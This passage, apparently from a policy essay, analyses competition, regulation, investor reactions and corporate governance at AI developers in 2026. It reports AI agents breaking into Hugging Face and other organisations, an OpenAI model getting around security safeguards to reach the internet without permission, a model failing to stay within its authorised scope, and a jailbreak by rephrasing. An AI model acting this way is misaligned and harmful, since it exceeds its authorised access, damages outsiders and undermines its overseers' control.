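| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | about 29% | about −0.14 | about −0.27 |

The last column assumes that the remaining firms adjust to having one fewer rival. With three firms, racing only breaks even, so three is the critical market size in this example. With five, each firm expects to lose by racing but would lose about twice as much by leaving. A firm that leaves gives up its chance of the prize, and the chance of disaster falls only from about 29% to 27%. Dziuda explains the full model's result the same way, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

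A credible promise to go slower can help, even if only one firm makes it. In the two-firm race, suppose one firm binds itself to put 10% of its resources into speed instead of 20%. The other firm's best choice then falls to about 15%. The chance of disaster drops from 20% to about 13%. The cautious firm's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38.

The promise has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do better by going back up to about 18%. The rival also gains much more than the firm that made the promise, so each would prefer the other to go first. With more firms, the benefit nearly disappears. If one of five firms halves its share, the other four cut theirs only from about 29% to 27%, and the cautious firm ends up slightly worse off.

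### Would a worse disaster stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even the risk of an extreme disaster would not stop companies from racing. In Tan's model, a developer chooses between deploying AGI now and waiting while a rival deploys it. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, the developer faces the same harm under either option, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A larger potential catastrophe then does not deter developers, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

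In the simplified race, the cost of a disaster does not cancel out. If a disaster costs each firm 10 instead of 1, five firms cut their spending on speed from about 29% to 7%. They still race, and each now expects to lose about 0.49 because the disaster, though less likely, is much worse. The firms slow down because each one's caution makes a disaster less likely, whereas in Tan's model waiting gives a developer no protection from its rival's mistakes. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a developer that slows down makes the world safer or just lets an equally careless developer win.

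A model from the research organisation RAND treats the AGI race as a decision made by states. According to Tan's summary, mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's own model reaches a different result, which Tan attributes to timing, since RAND's states choose before the race begins and Tan's developers are already in it. If that is right, an agreement not to start racing is easier to keep than an agreement to stop.

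All these results depend on how much more a developer gains by coming first than by coming second. Halving the prize in the simplified race cuts the five firms' spending on speed from about 29% to 21%. Tan assumes the second developer gets almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The AI market so far looks less extreme than winner-takes-all, since several companies earn large revenues from similar products. But the race models concern a future system that might end this kind of competition, so today's market is weak evidence against them.

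### How both models can be right

In Tsoy's model, firms compete on safety, because a firm that has fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. In a race, firms give up safety to compete, because resources used for safety can't be used for speed, and a catastrophe harms the cautious firm as much as the reckless one.

Competition can make a frontier developer more careful about some risks and less careful about others. The developer may work hard to stop its chatbot giving bad legal advice, because business customers would leave, yet cut short its tests of whether the next model could help someone build a weapon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment against many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes. It cites a growing number of stories about leading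 companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories show that companies hurried, but they don't establish that the companies would have taken longer with fewer rivals.

A company's total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to whether competition is making it more careful. The total could rise every year because customers demand reliable products, while the share that protects against catastrophe shrinks. Some safety work may improve reliability and also protect against catastrophe, which would make the conflict between the two goals less severe. For example, training an agent to stay within its assigned task might prevent it from deleting a customer's files and from breaking into another company's computers.

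Neither Tsoy's model nor the race models fit the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 very well, because most of the harm may have fallen on outsiders. Tsoy's model includes only accidents that cost the firm money, and the race models cover disasters that hurt everyone, including the developer.

The two models also have different implications for how many companies there should be. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging developers can sometimes improve welfare. Mergers would not necessarily weaken the pressure in Tsoy's model, which comes from competition between the firms that build on AI models. In principle, with two or three frontier developers and hundreds of downstream firms, the race could slow while downstream competition still penalized everyday faults. However, the remaining developers would probably charge more, and customers unhappy with one would have fewer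 alternatives.

### Why companies in a race may ask for rules

If a rule made all five firms in the simplified race halve their spending on speed, from about 29% of their resources to 14%, each firm's expected payoff would rise from about −0.14 to 0.03. If only one firm did this and the others did not respond, its payoff would fall to about −0.17. Each firm would therefore refuse to slow down alone but welcome a rule that made everyone do so. Mowshowitz attributes the same position to Anthropic, reading its prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

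Bueno de Mesquita concludes in the UChicago News article that AI companies calling for industry-wide rules may be acting partly in their own interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This also explains how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on building it. But a company that is ahead may also want rules that newcomers would struggle to afford to follow, and any company risks little by publicly asking for rules if it expects governments to ignore the request.

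Companies that work together can also benefit from rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that supplies an AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to split the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist adds to that. In the paper's numerical example, safety reaches 0.5 without any rules. If the two split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25.

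If a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching at least 0.49, the developer knows that the specialist must meet this standard regardless, so the developer contributes nothing. The specialist stops at 0.49, which makes the product slightly less safe than it was without the rule. A weaker standard can reduce safety even more. With the same equal split, the formulas imply that a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, about a quarter below its level without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak standard reduces safety in this way.

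Rules for both companies can make everyone better off. If the developer's model must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each company's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this with an informal promise. Once the developer had delivered a model at 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, and a developer that expected this would do less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

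Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference partly to their simplified costs and their omission of competition between downstream firms. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much safety work to do. Tsoy's provider does the work first, so doing less leaves it with less to offer when it negotiates its fee. The danger of a weak downstream rule may therefore depend on whether companies sign long contracts before or after they can see how safe an AI model is.

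### What data would test these models

Testing Tsoy's model would require data on how much downstream firms spend on safety training, and how often their products fail, in markets with different numbers of competitors. A change in pricing would provide a cleaner test. If a provider moved some of its business customers from usage fees to fixed fees, its safety work for those customers should increase relative to its work for the rest. Researchers would also have to check whether the customers responded by doing less safety work themselves.

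The most useful figure for testing the race models would be the share of computing power and staff time that each developer gives to safety. Tomei and colleagues have proposed that companies disclose the computing share every quarter. Researchers could then see whether it falls when a strong new competitor appears, and whether it falls more at companies with a narrow lead. The figures would need to separate work on catastrophic risks from work that makes products more reliable, which is difficult because the same training often does both. Researchers cannot observe the chance of catastrophe directly, so they would have to rely on substitutes such as how long a developer tests a model before release and which planned tests it skips.

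Pauses offer a test of whether commitments work. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a believable postponement like Anthropic's should lead its rivals to slow down. To check this, outsiders would need the dates and sizes of the rivals' training runs, which companies rarely publish. Even with this information, the test would be hard to interpret, because several developers disclosed break-ins in the same few months and may have slowed down for that reason. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so researchers may never have enough cases to separate the effect of competition from other changes at the time. The downstream market has far more firms, and a rule that applied to them in one country but not in another would allow a much better test of whether weak regulation backfires.

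## Do customers and investors reward safer AI companies?

The claim that safety sells can mean that buyers pay for a model that is safe for them, one that keeps their data private and their files intact. It can also mean that they pay for a model that is safe for others, such as the owners of computer systems it might attack. Businesses have obvious reasons to pay for their own protection. If buyers also paid to protect outsiders, the market would correct some of the externalities that Tsoy's model of competing firms leaves out.

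To test whether customers reward safety, an experiment could offer similar buyers two equally capable models, one less dangerous to outsiders, and raise the safer model's price until they stopped choosing it. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues had a similar design, but its label described accuracy, which benefited the participants themselves. Surveys give weaker evidence because respondents can say they value safety without paying for it, and companies that sell AI have an interest in the results.

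Events in 2026 show how customers and investors actually spent their money, although several things changed at once in each case. Most of these events concern Anthropic, whose prospectus describes its business in detail.

### What buyers can see

Before signing a contract, a buyer can check a model's price, its speed, how often it refuses requests and how well it does the buyer's own work. These checks rarely reveal dangers to third parties. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) adds that models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that some people distrust independent evaluators for having close ties to the industry.

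The first person in a business to choose a model is often an employee who already uses it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors that people who try Claude on their own "become advocates within their organizations". A programmer who has used Claude for a month can tell colleagues whether its code works, but can't tell from using it how well Anthropic protects the model from theft.

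Buyers may also call a product "safe" for reasons that conflict with public safety. Mills reports that some people see open models as a safer alternative to the leading developers' products. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its data in-house, and no supplier can cut off its access. But suppliers also can't cut off a criminal who downloads the same model.

### The Pentagon dispute

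In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, the customer wanted fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later insisted on access to it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 4 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

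According to Particle News, the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Government work supplied little of Anthropic's revenue, so the larger danger was losing other customers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts and having their services disrupted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well, so a firm might have to check software that a supplier built on Claude.

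Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That ruling alone was enough to keep restrictions on contractors in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government urged it to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had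 reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without malicious intent if it might restrict functions that the government believes it needs. This matters for any company that limits how customers use its models. The judges noted that Anthropic trains the model, could in theory send it updates, and had supplied a model that sometimes refused the government's requests. They therefore treated a restriction meant to protect people outside the contract as a sign of unreliable supply. If large private customers took the same view, every such restriction would give them a reason to buy from another company.

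Most private customers did not react that way. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, Particle News reports. The number of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew about twelvefold in the year to September, according to Financial Express.

But this growth is poor evidence that the refusal attracted anyone. Anthropic credits improved models such as Opus 4.5. The New Republic reports that two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so total revenue is a weak guide to how thousands of smaller customers felt about the refusal. To measure how much business Anthropic lost because of the dispute, a researcher could compare firms that hold defence contracts with similar firms that do not, before and after March. A sudden rise in new subscribers in the days after the refusal would be better evidence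 that it attracted customers, especially if surveys found that those subscribers knew about the dispute.

The refusal did win Anthropic allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former senior military officers and industry trade associations filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. Such support may help a company recruit staff or influence policy, but signing a brief is a much smaller commitment than moving a contract.

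The government also had more power than an ordinary dissatisfied customer. Most customers can only take their own money elsewhere, but the Pentagon could restrict what thousands of other companies bought. Anthropic faced a political penalty for protecting outsiders, and the dispute mainly shows that a company can survive such a penalty when the customer supplies little of its revenue and demand from everyone else is growing quickly.

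### Customers who wanted their data deleted

Many businesses have zero data retention contracts with AI companies, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for Fable 5 and its related Mythos models. It would keep the data for 30 days to look for misuse that a single request might not reveal. Anthropic says it then deletes the data unless its automated safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. It also says it records every access to the data in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

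The rule posed a problem for customers with confidential information. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) warned users in medicine, finance and law about it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Many businesses also declined to use the model.

Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement in less than three months. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that it did so when it launched the next versions, after businesses had objected and OpenAI had adopted zero retention. Anthropic says a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention.

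This is good evidence that customers can change a safety policy, but they used their influence to protect their own data. Some of the rule's possible benefits went to potential victims of misuse, who had no contract with Anthropic to threaten to cancel. If the new system catches as much misuse as the old rule did, customers will have pushed Anthropic to find a less intrusive safeguard, and everyone will be better off. If it catches less, customers will have gained privacy while other people became less safe. Anthropic has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot yet tell which happened.

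It is also unclear how much revenue the rule cost. Mowshowitz gave it as one of several causes of the third-quarter slowdown, and price cuts also contributed. New model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Adding that sum back would raise third-quarter growth only from 47% to about 52%, still far below the previous quarter's rate, so most of the slowdown had causes other than price cuts.

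Fable 5 had also been unavailable for nearly three weeks. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by disabling the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, the first day of the third quarter, so almost all the sales lost during the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. The interruption could still have reduced later sales if customers had moved their work elsewhere and not come back.

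Fortune (2026) traces the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. According to media reports that Fortune cites, Amazon's researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Fortune suggests that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars. That would be a strong financial incentive for safety, but it would come from the government's power to halt sales, which officials used in this case only after Amazon told them about the fault.

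### After the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. Because the direct victim was another company, the breach is a better test than a fault in ChatGPT would be of whether customers punish an AI company for harming outsiders.

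Any punishment OpenAI faced over the breach was too small to give its closest rival, Anthropic, a visible advantage. Anthropic would have been an obvious choice for businesses leaving OpenAI, but Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter.

Customers had little time to think of Anthropic as the safer choice, however. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI on principle had nine days before learning that Anthropic had a similar problem, and large companies seldom change suppliers that quickly. Meta disclosed a break-in by its own model on 5 August, and Google followed in September. OpenAI also released Astra in September, and the new model may have brought in more business than the breach drove away.

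When every leading developer has the same fault, customers have no better alternative, so market pressure on any one of them is weak. The shared fault may even make disclosure easier, because a company that expects its rivals to make similar admissions loses less by making its own. Customers who reacted strongly to each admission could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU, and a company that had never looked would have had nothing to announce. Buyers who want safer suppliers would do better to ask how each one searches for incidents than to count the incidents it reports.

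Comparing OpenAI's total revenue before and after July would not show whether it lost business because of the breach, since revenue also depends on Astra, price changes and the growth of the whole market. It would be more useful to know whether customers that run sensitive computer systems cut their spending more than others did, or whether new contracts began to include terms on how OpenAI tests its agents. Even then, a hospital that asked for tighter controls might only be worried about its own network.

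### Grok's images

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people without their consent. These users wanted the feature, so any market pressure had to come from other customers.

A drop in Grok's subscriptions after the scandal would be some evidence that other users cared about the victims, although people might also have left because they feared for their own photographs. Stable subscriptions would be just as hard to interpret, because Grok is part of the social network X and users who disliked the images might stay for reasons unrelated to AI. If xAI restricted the feature because governments threatened to act, the change would not count as market correction.

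### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Nearly a third of the 335-page document describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In October, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

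In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also mentions possible nationalisation as a political risk.

A company can raise a record sum from investors while prominent safety advocates oppose it. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters. The amount raised does not show whether investors valued Anthropic's safety work, ignored it or put up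 with it in order to own a fast-growing business.

Before Anthropic's listing, institutional investors told the company to aim for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and none of their reported reasons was about the safety of its models. They cited volatile markets, too much existing exposure to AI, political opposition to data centres, and doubts about when companies such as Amazon and Meta would profit from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. These reasons come from the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, however, and investors may have had other concerns that they did not pass on.

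PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, published a scorecard in June that points the same way. It rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 using five weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% |
| Capital efficiency | 20% |
| Governance | 20% |
| Durability of its advantage over rivals | 20% |
| Independence in computing power | 15% |

Safety has no separate weight in the rating. An accident that drove away customers would lower the score for revenue quality, and one that exposed weak oversight might lower the score for governance. Governance has a weight of 20%, so losing a full point there would reduce the overall rating by only 0.2. An accident that hurt outsiders but didn't affect Anthropic's customers or management might not change the rating at all. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their formula for valuing an AI investment.

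### Why the shares rose when Anthropic delayed training

Investors appeared to reward caution when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing its next model's training by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

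Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, offers another explanation. MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares regardless of the news. Their buying could explain some of the further gain of about 8% after the opening. It explains the early jump less well, though traders may have bought in the morning to sell to those funds later. If investors already knew about the addition, the price should have reflected part of its effect before that day.

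The delay may not have been news either. Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay to protect a new model against theft, and Tech Trenches believes this was the same one. If so, investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and the share price must have moved for another reason. One possible reason is an unconfirmed rumour, which AI industry insiders had discussed over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. This could have persuaded some investors that its technology was further ahead than they had thought. Another is that Amodei's essay announcing the delay also called for rules that would slow down every frontier developer, and shareholders may have liked the prospect of slower rivals.

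Economists usually use an event study for this kind of problem, to estimate how much of a share's movement is unusual. The abnormal return is R − (α + βR_m), where R is the share's return on the day, R_m is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. Researchers estimate α and β from trading before the event, often over many months. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few for a useful estimate. Even with a longer history, an event study could not separate the effect of the delay from that of other company news on the same day.

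The rise makes it harder to argue that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down, since they did not sell on the day Anthropic announced a six-week delay. But a safer model could raise a company's value by preventing thefts, lawsuits and lost contracts, even if its shareholders cared nothing about outsiders.

The break-ins by Google's and Meta's models might be better subjects for an event study, because both companies' shares have traded for years and the harm fell on other organisations. But their advertising businesses are so large that, even if an AI incident seriously worried investors, the effect on the share price could be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

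## Can ownership, control and pay inside a company protect safety?

Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares or vote for directors who will speed the company up. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit the second option by giving some power to people who are meant to put safety ahead of revenue. How much this protects safety depends on who can use that power and who can override it.

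### Capping profit and widening directors' duties

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns (at 100 times their investment for the earliest backers) and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Such a cap gives investors less reason to push for a dangerous gamble with an enormous payoff, because they would not receive most of it. Returns below the cap are unaffected, so an early backer who invested a hypothetical $10 million would want growth as much as any ordinary shareholder until the stake had returned $1 billion.

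OpenAI's nonprofit could enforce the profit cap, but investors could refuse to put in more money while the cap remained. OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who says the need for funds left OpenAI with the best structure it could get, though nobody would have chosen it.

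The restructuring also made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against investors' returns and the interests of people the company materially affects.

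This duty helps directors defend an expensive delay in court. But it sets no minimum, so directors who never delayed anything could also claim to have struck a balance. Delaware law, which governs both companies, allows only shareholders to sue over that balance, so the owner of a computer system that a model had broken into could not use the duty to demand more caution.

### When mission guardians use their power

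*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Idan Reiter, 2026) identifies only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. Boycotts of Unilever followed, and seven US states sold pension fund holdings in the company worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls.

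The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. Many of the employees who wanted Altman back held valuable shares in OpenAI. He returned within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

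Fried concludes that the board's attempt to increase safety reduced it, because the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats and leading safety researchers later left. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted. It is clearer that legal authority was not enough. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but people without a vote reversed the decision by threatening to take their labour and money elsewhere.

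Since the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, not just advise on them. But Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried says Altman selected that board. The veto is a weaker safeguard if the people who hold it have already approved the plan as company directors.

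State attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security, so OpenAI would need their consent to weaken the arrangement. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic divides control between an independent trust and its seven founders. It designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its power grew in stages from one of five board seats, and it receives advance notice of certain important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

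The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. A board normally can, but Gioino reports that certain decisions by Anthropic's directors need more than a simple majority. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it designed the Trust, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

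The founders hold a single Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can control its votes and stop other shareholders from electing a director they oppose.

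The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founders' share, but the company added one in a later draft, with no expiry date, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as everyone else's. Once most founders have left and the share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow an outsider trying to take control.

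The Trust's influence also depends on who can override it. In June 2026, before the prospectus became public, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried considered this a strength, because trustees who fear removal will avoid extreme decisions. Mowshowitz later concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is a weak check on the founders whenever the staff support them, as OpenAI's staff supported Altman.

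The founder control that keeps outside investors from forcing Anthropic to hurry would also keep them from forcing it to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholders' attempts to raise policy issues about children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The shareholders wanted more caution than the managers did, and a structure like Anthropic's would not have helped them.

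The people in these positions also need to be able to recognise a dangerous plan. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the Trust had three members by August 2026 instead of the intended five. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. Kingston thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well.

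Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the public filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A drug company executive knows a good deal about testing products before release, but neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for technical advice.

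### Written promises to pause

Developers also publish policies that limit their own decisions. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have particular safeguards in place, or stop, if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Managers can cite the policy when they refuse an early release, but the company can also change it. Karnofsky (2024) defended this flexibility in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He acknowledged that the commitments were often vague and explicitly preliminary, but argued that companies could improve them by trying them out, whereas waiting for a mature science of AI risk might take decades.

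Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

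The change makes sense for a company in a race. In the simplified race with five firms, a firm that slows down alone ends up worse off and barely reduces the chance of disaster. But a pledge to pause is most useful when the company has the most to lose by pausing, and that is the situation for which Anthropic withdrew its pledge. The new policy relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to criticise but do not stop a training run.

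### What the companies held back in 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed some of their work later that year. OpenAI's August pause came weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Lotz reports that OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

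| Step | Trigger | Stated cost | Length | Effect on later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Growing risk of its models, after the breach | Competitive cost, no figure | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | One-off |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | Competitive cost, no figure | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Applies to this pause only |
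| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | No figure | Open-ended | One-off |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident; better security and alignment | "Very substantial" in a close race | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic may extend it, but has not promised to repeat it |
| Anthropic's wait before new models help build successors | Risk that models improve one another too quickly for people to check | No figure | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | An experiment that may grow longer |

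Anthropic is using its delay to protect the next model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. If a lead of "a few months" means three, the six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Amodei also puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, of which six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter. The delay may also set Anthropic back further than it would have a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reports.

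Anthropic continued small-scale internal development during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These transfers slow the development of better models for as long as the staff stay in their new jobs, so they may set Anthropic back by more than the six-week delay in pretraining.

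Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse, improved. This delayed some launches. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had new products to pay for while the next training run was on hold.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date or see when training begins. Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned such a delay, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the postponement was probably real. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

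The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. It gives researchers time to study a new model before the model contributes to the next one, but Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges internal use safe. Anthropic also decides what counts as such research, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions, may improve both its safety and its abilities. Evaluators working inside the company could check those decisions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither has given them all the access this implies, partly to protect trade secrets.

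### Can pay reward safety?

Shares give executives and staff a financial interest in growth. Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares, including some stock options, at the end of September 2026. When the share price rose by $14.57 on the day he announced the training delay, his holding gained roughly $3.6 billion, before the cost of exercising any options. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. The 20% he would keep gained about $715 million.

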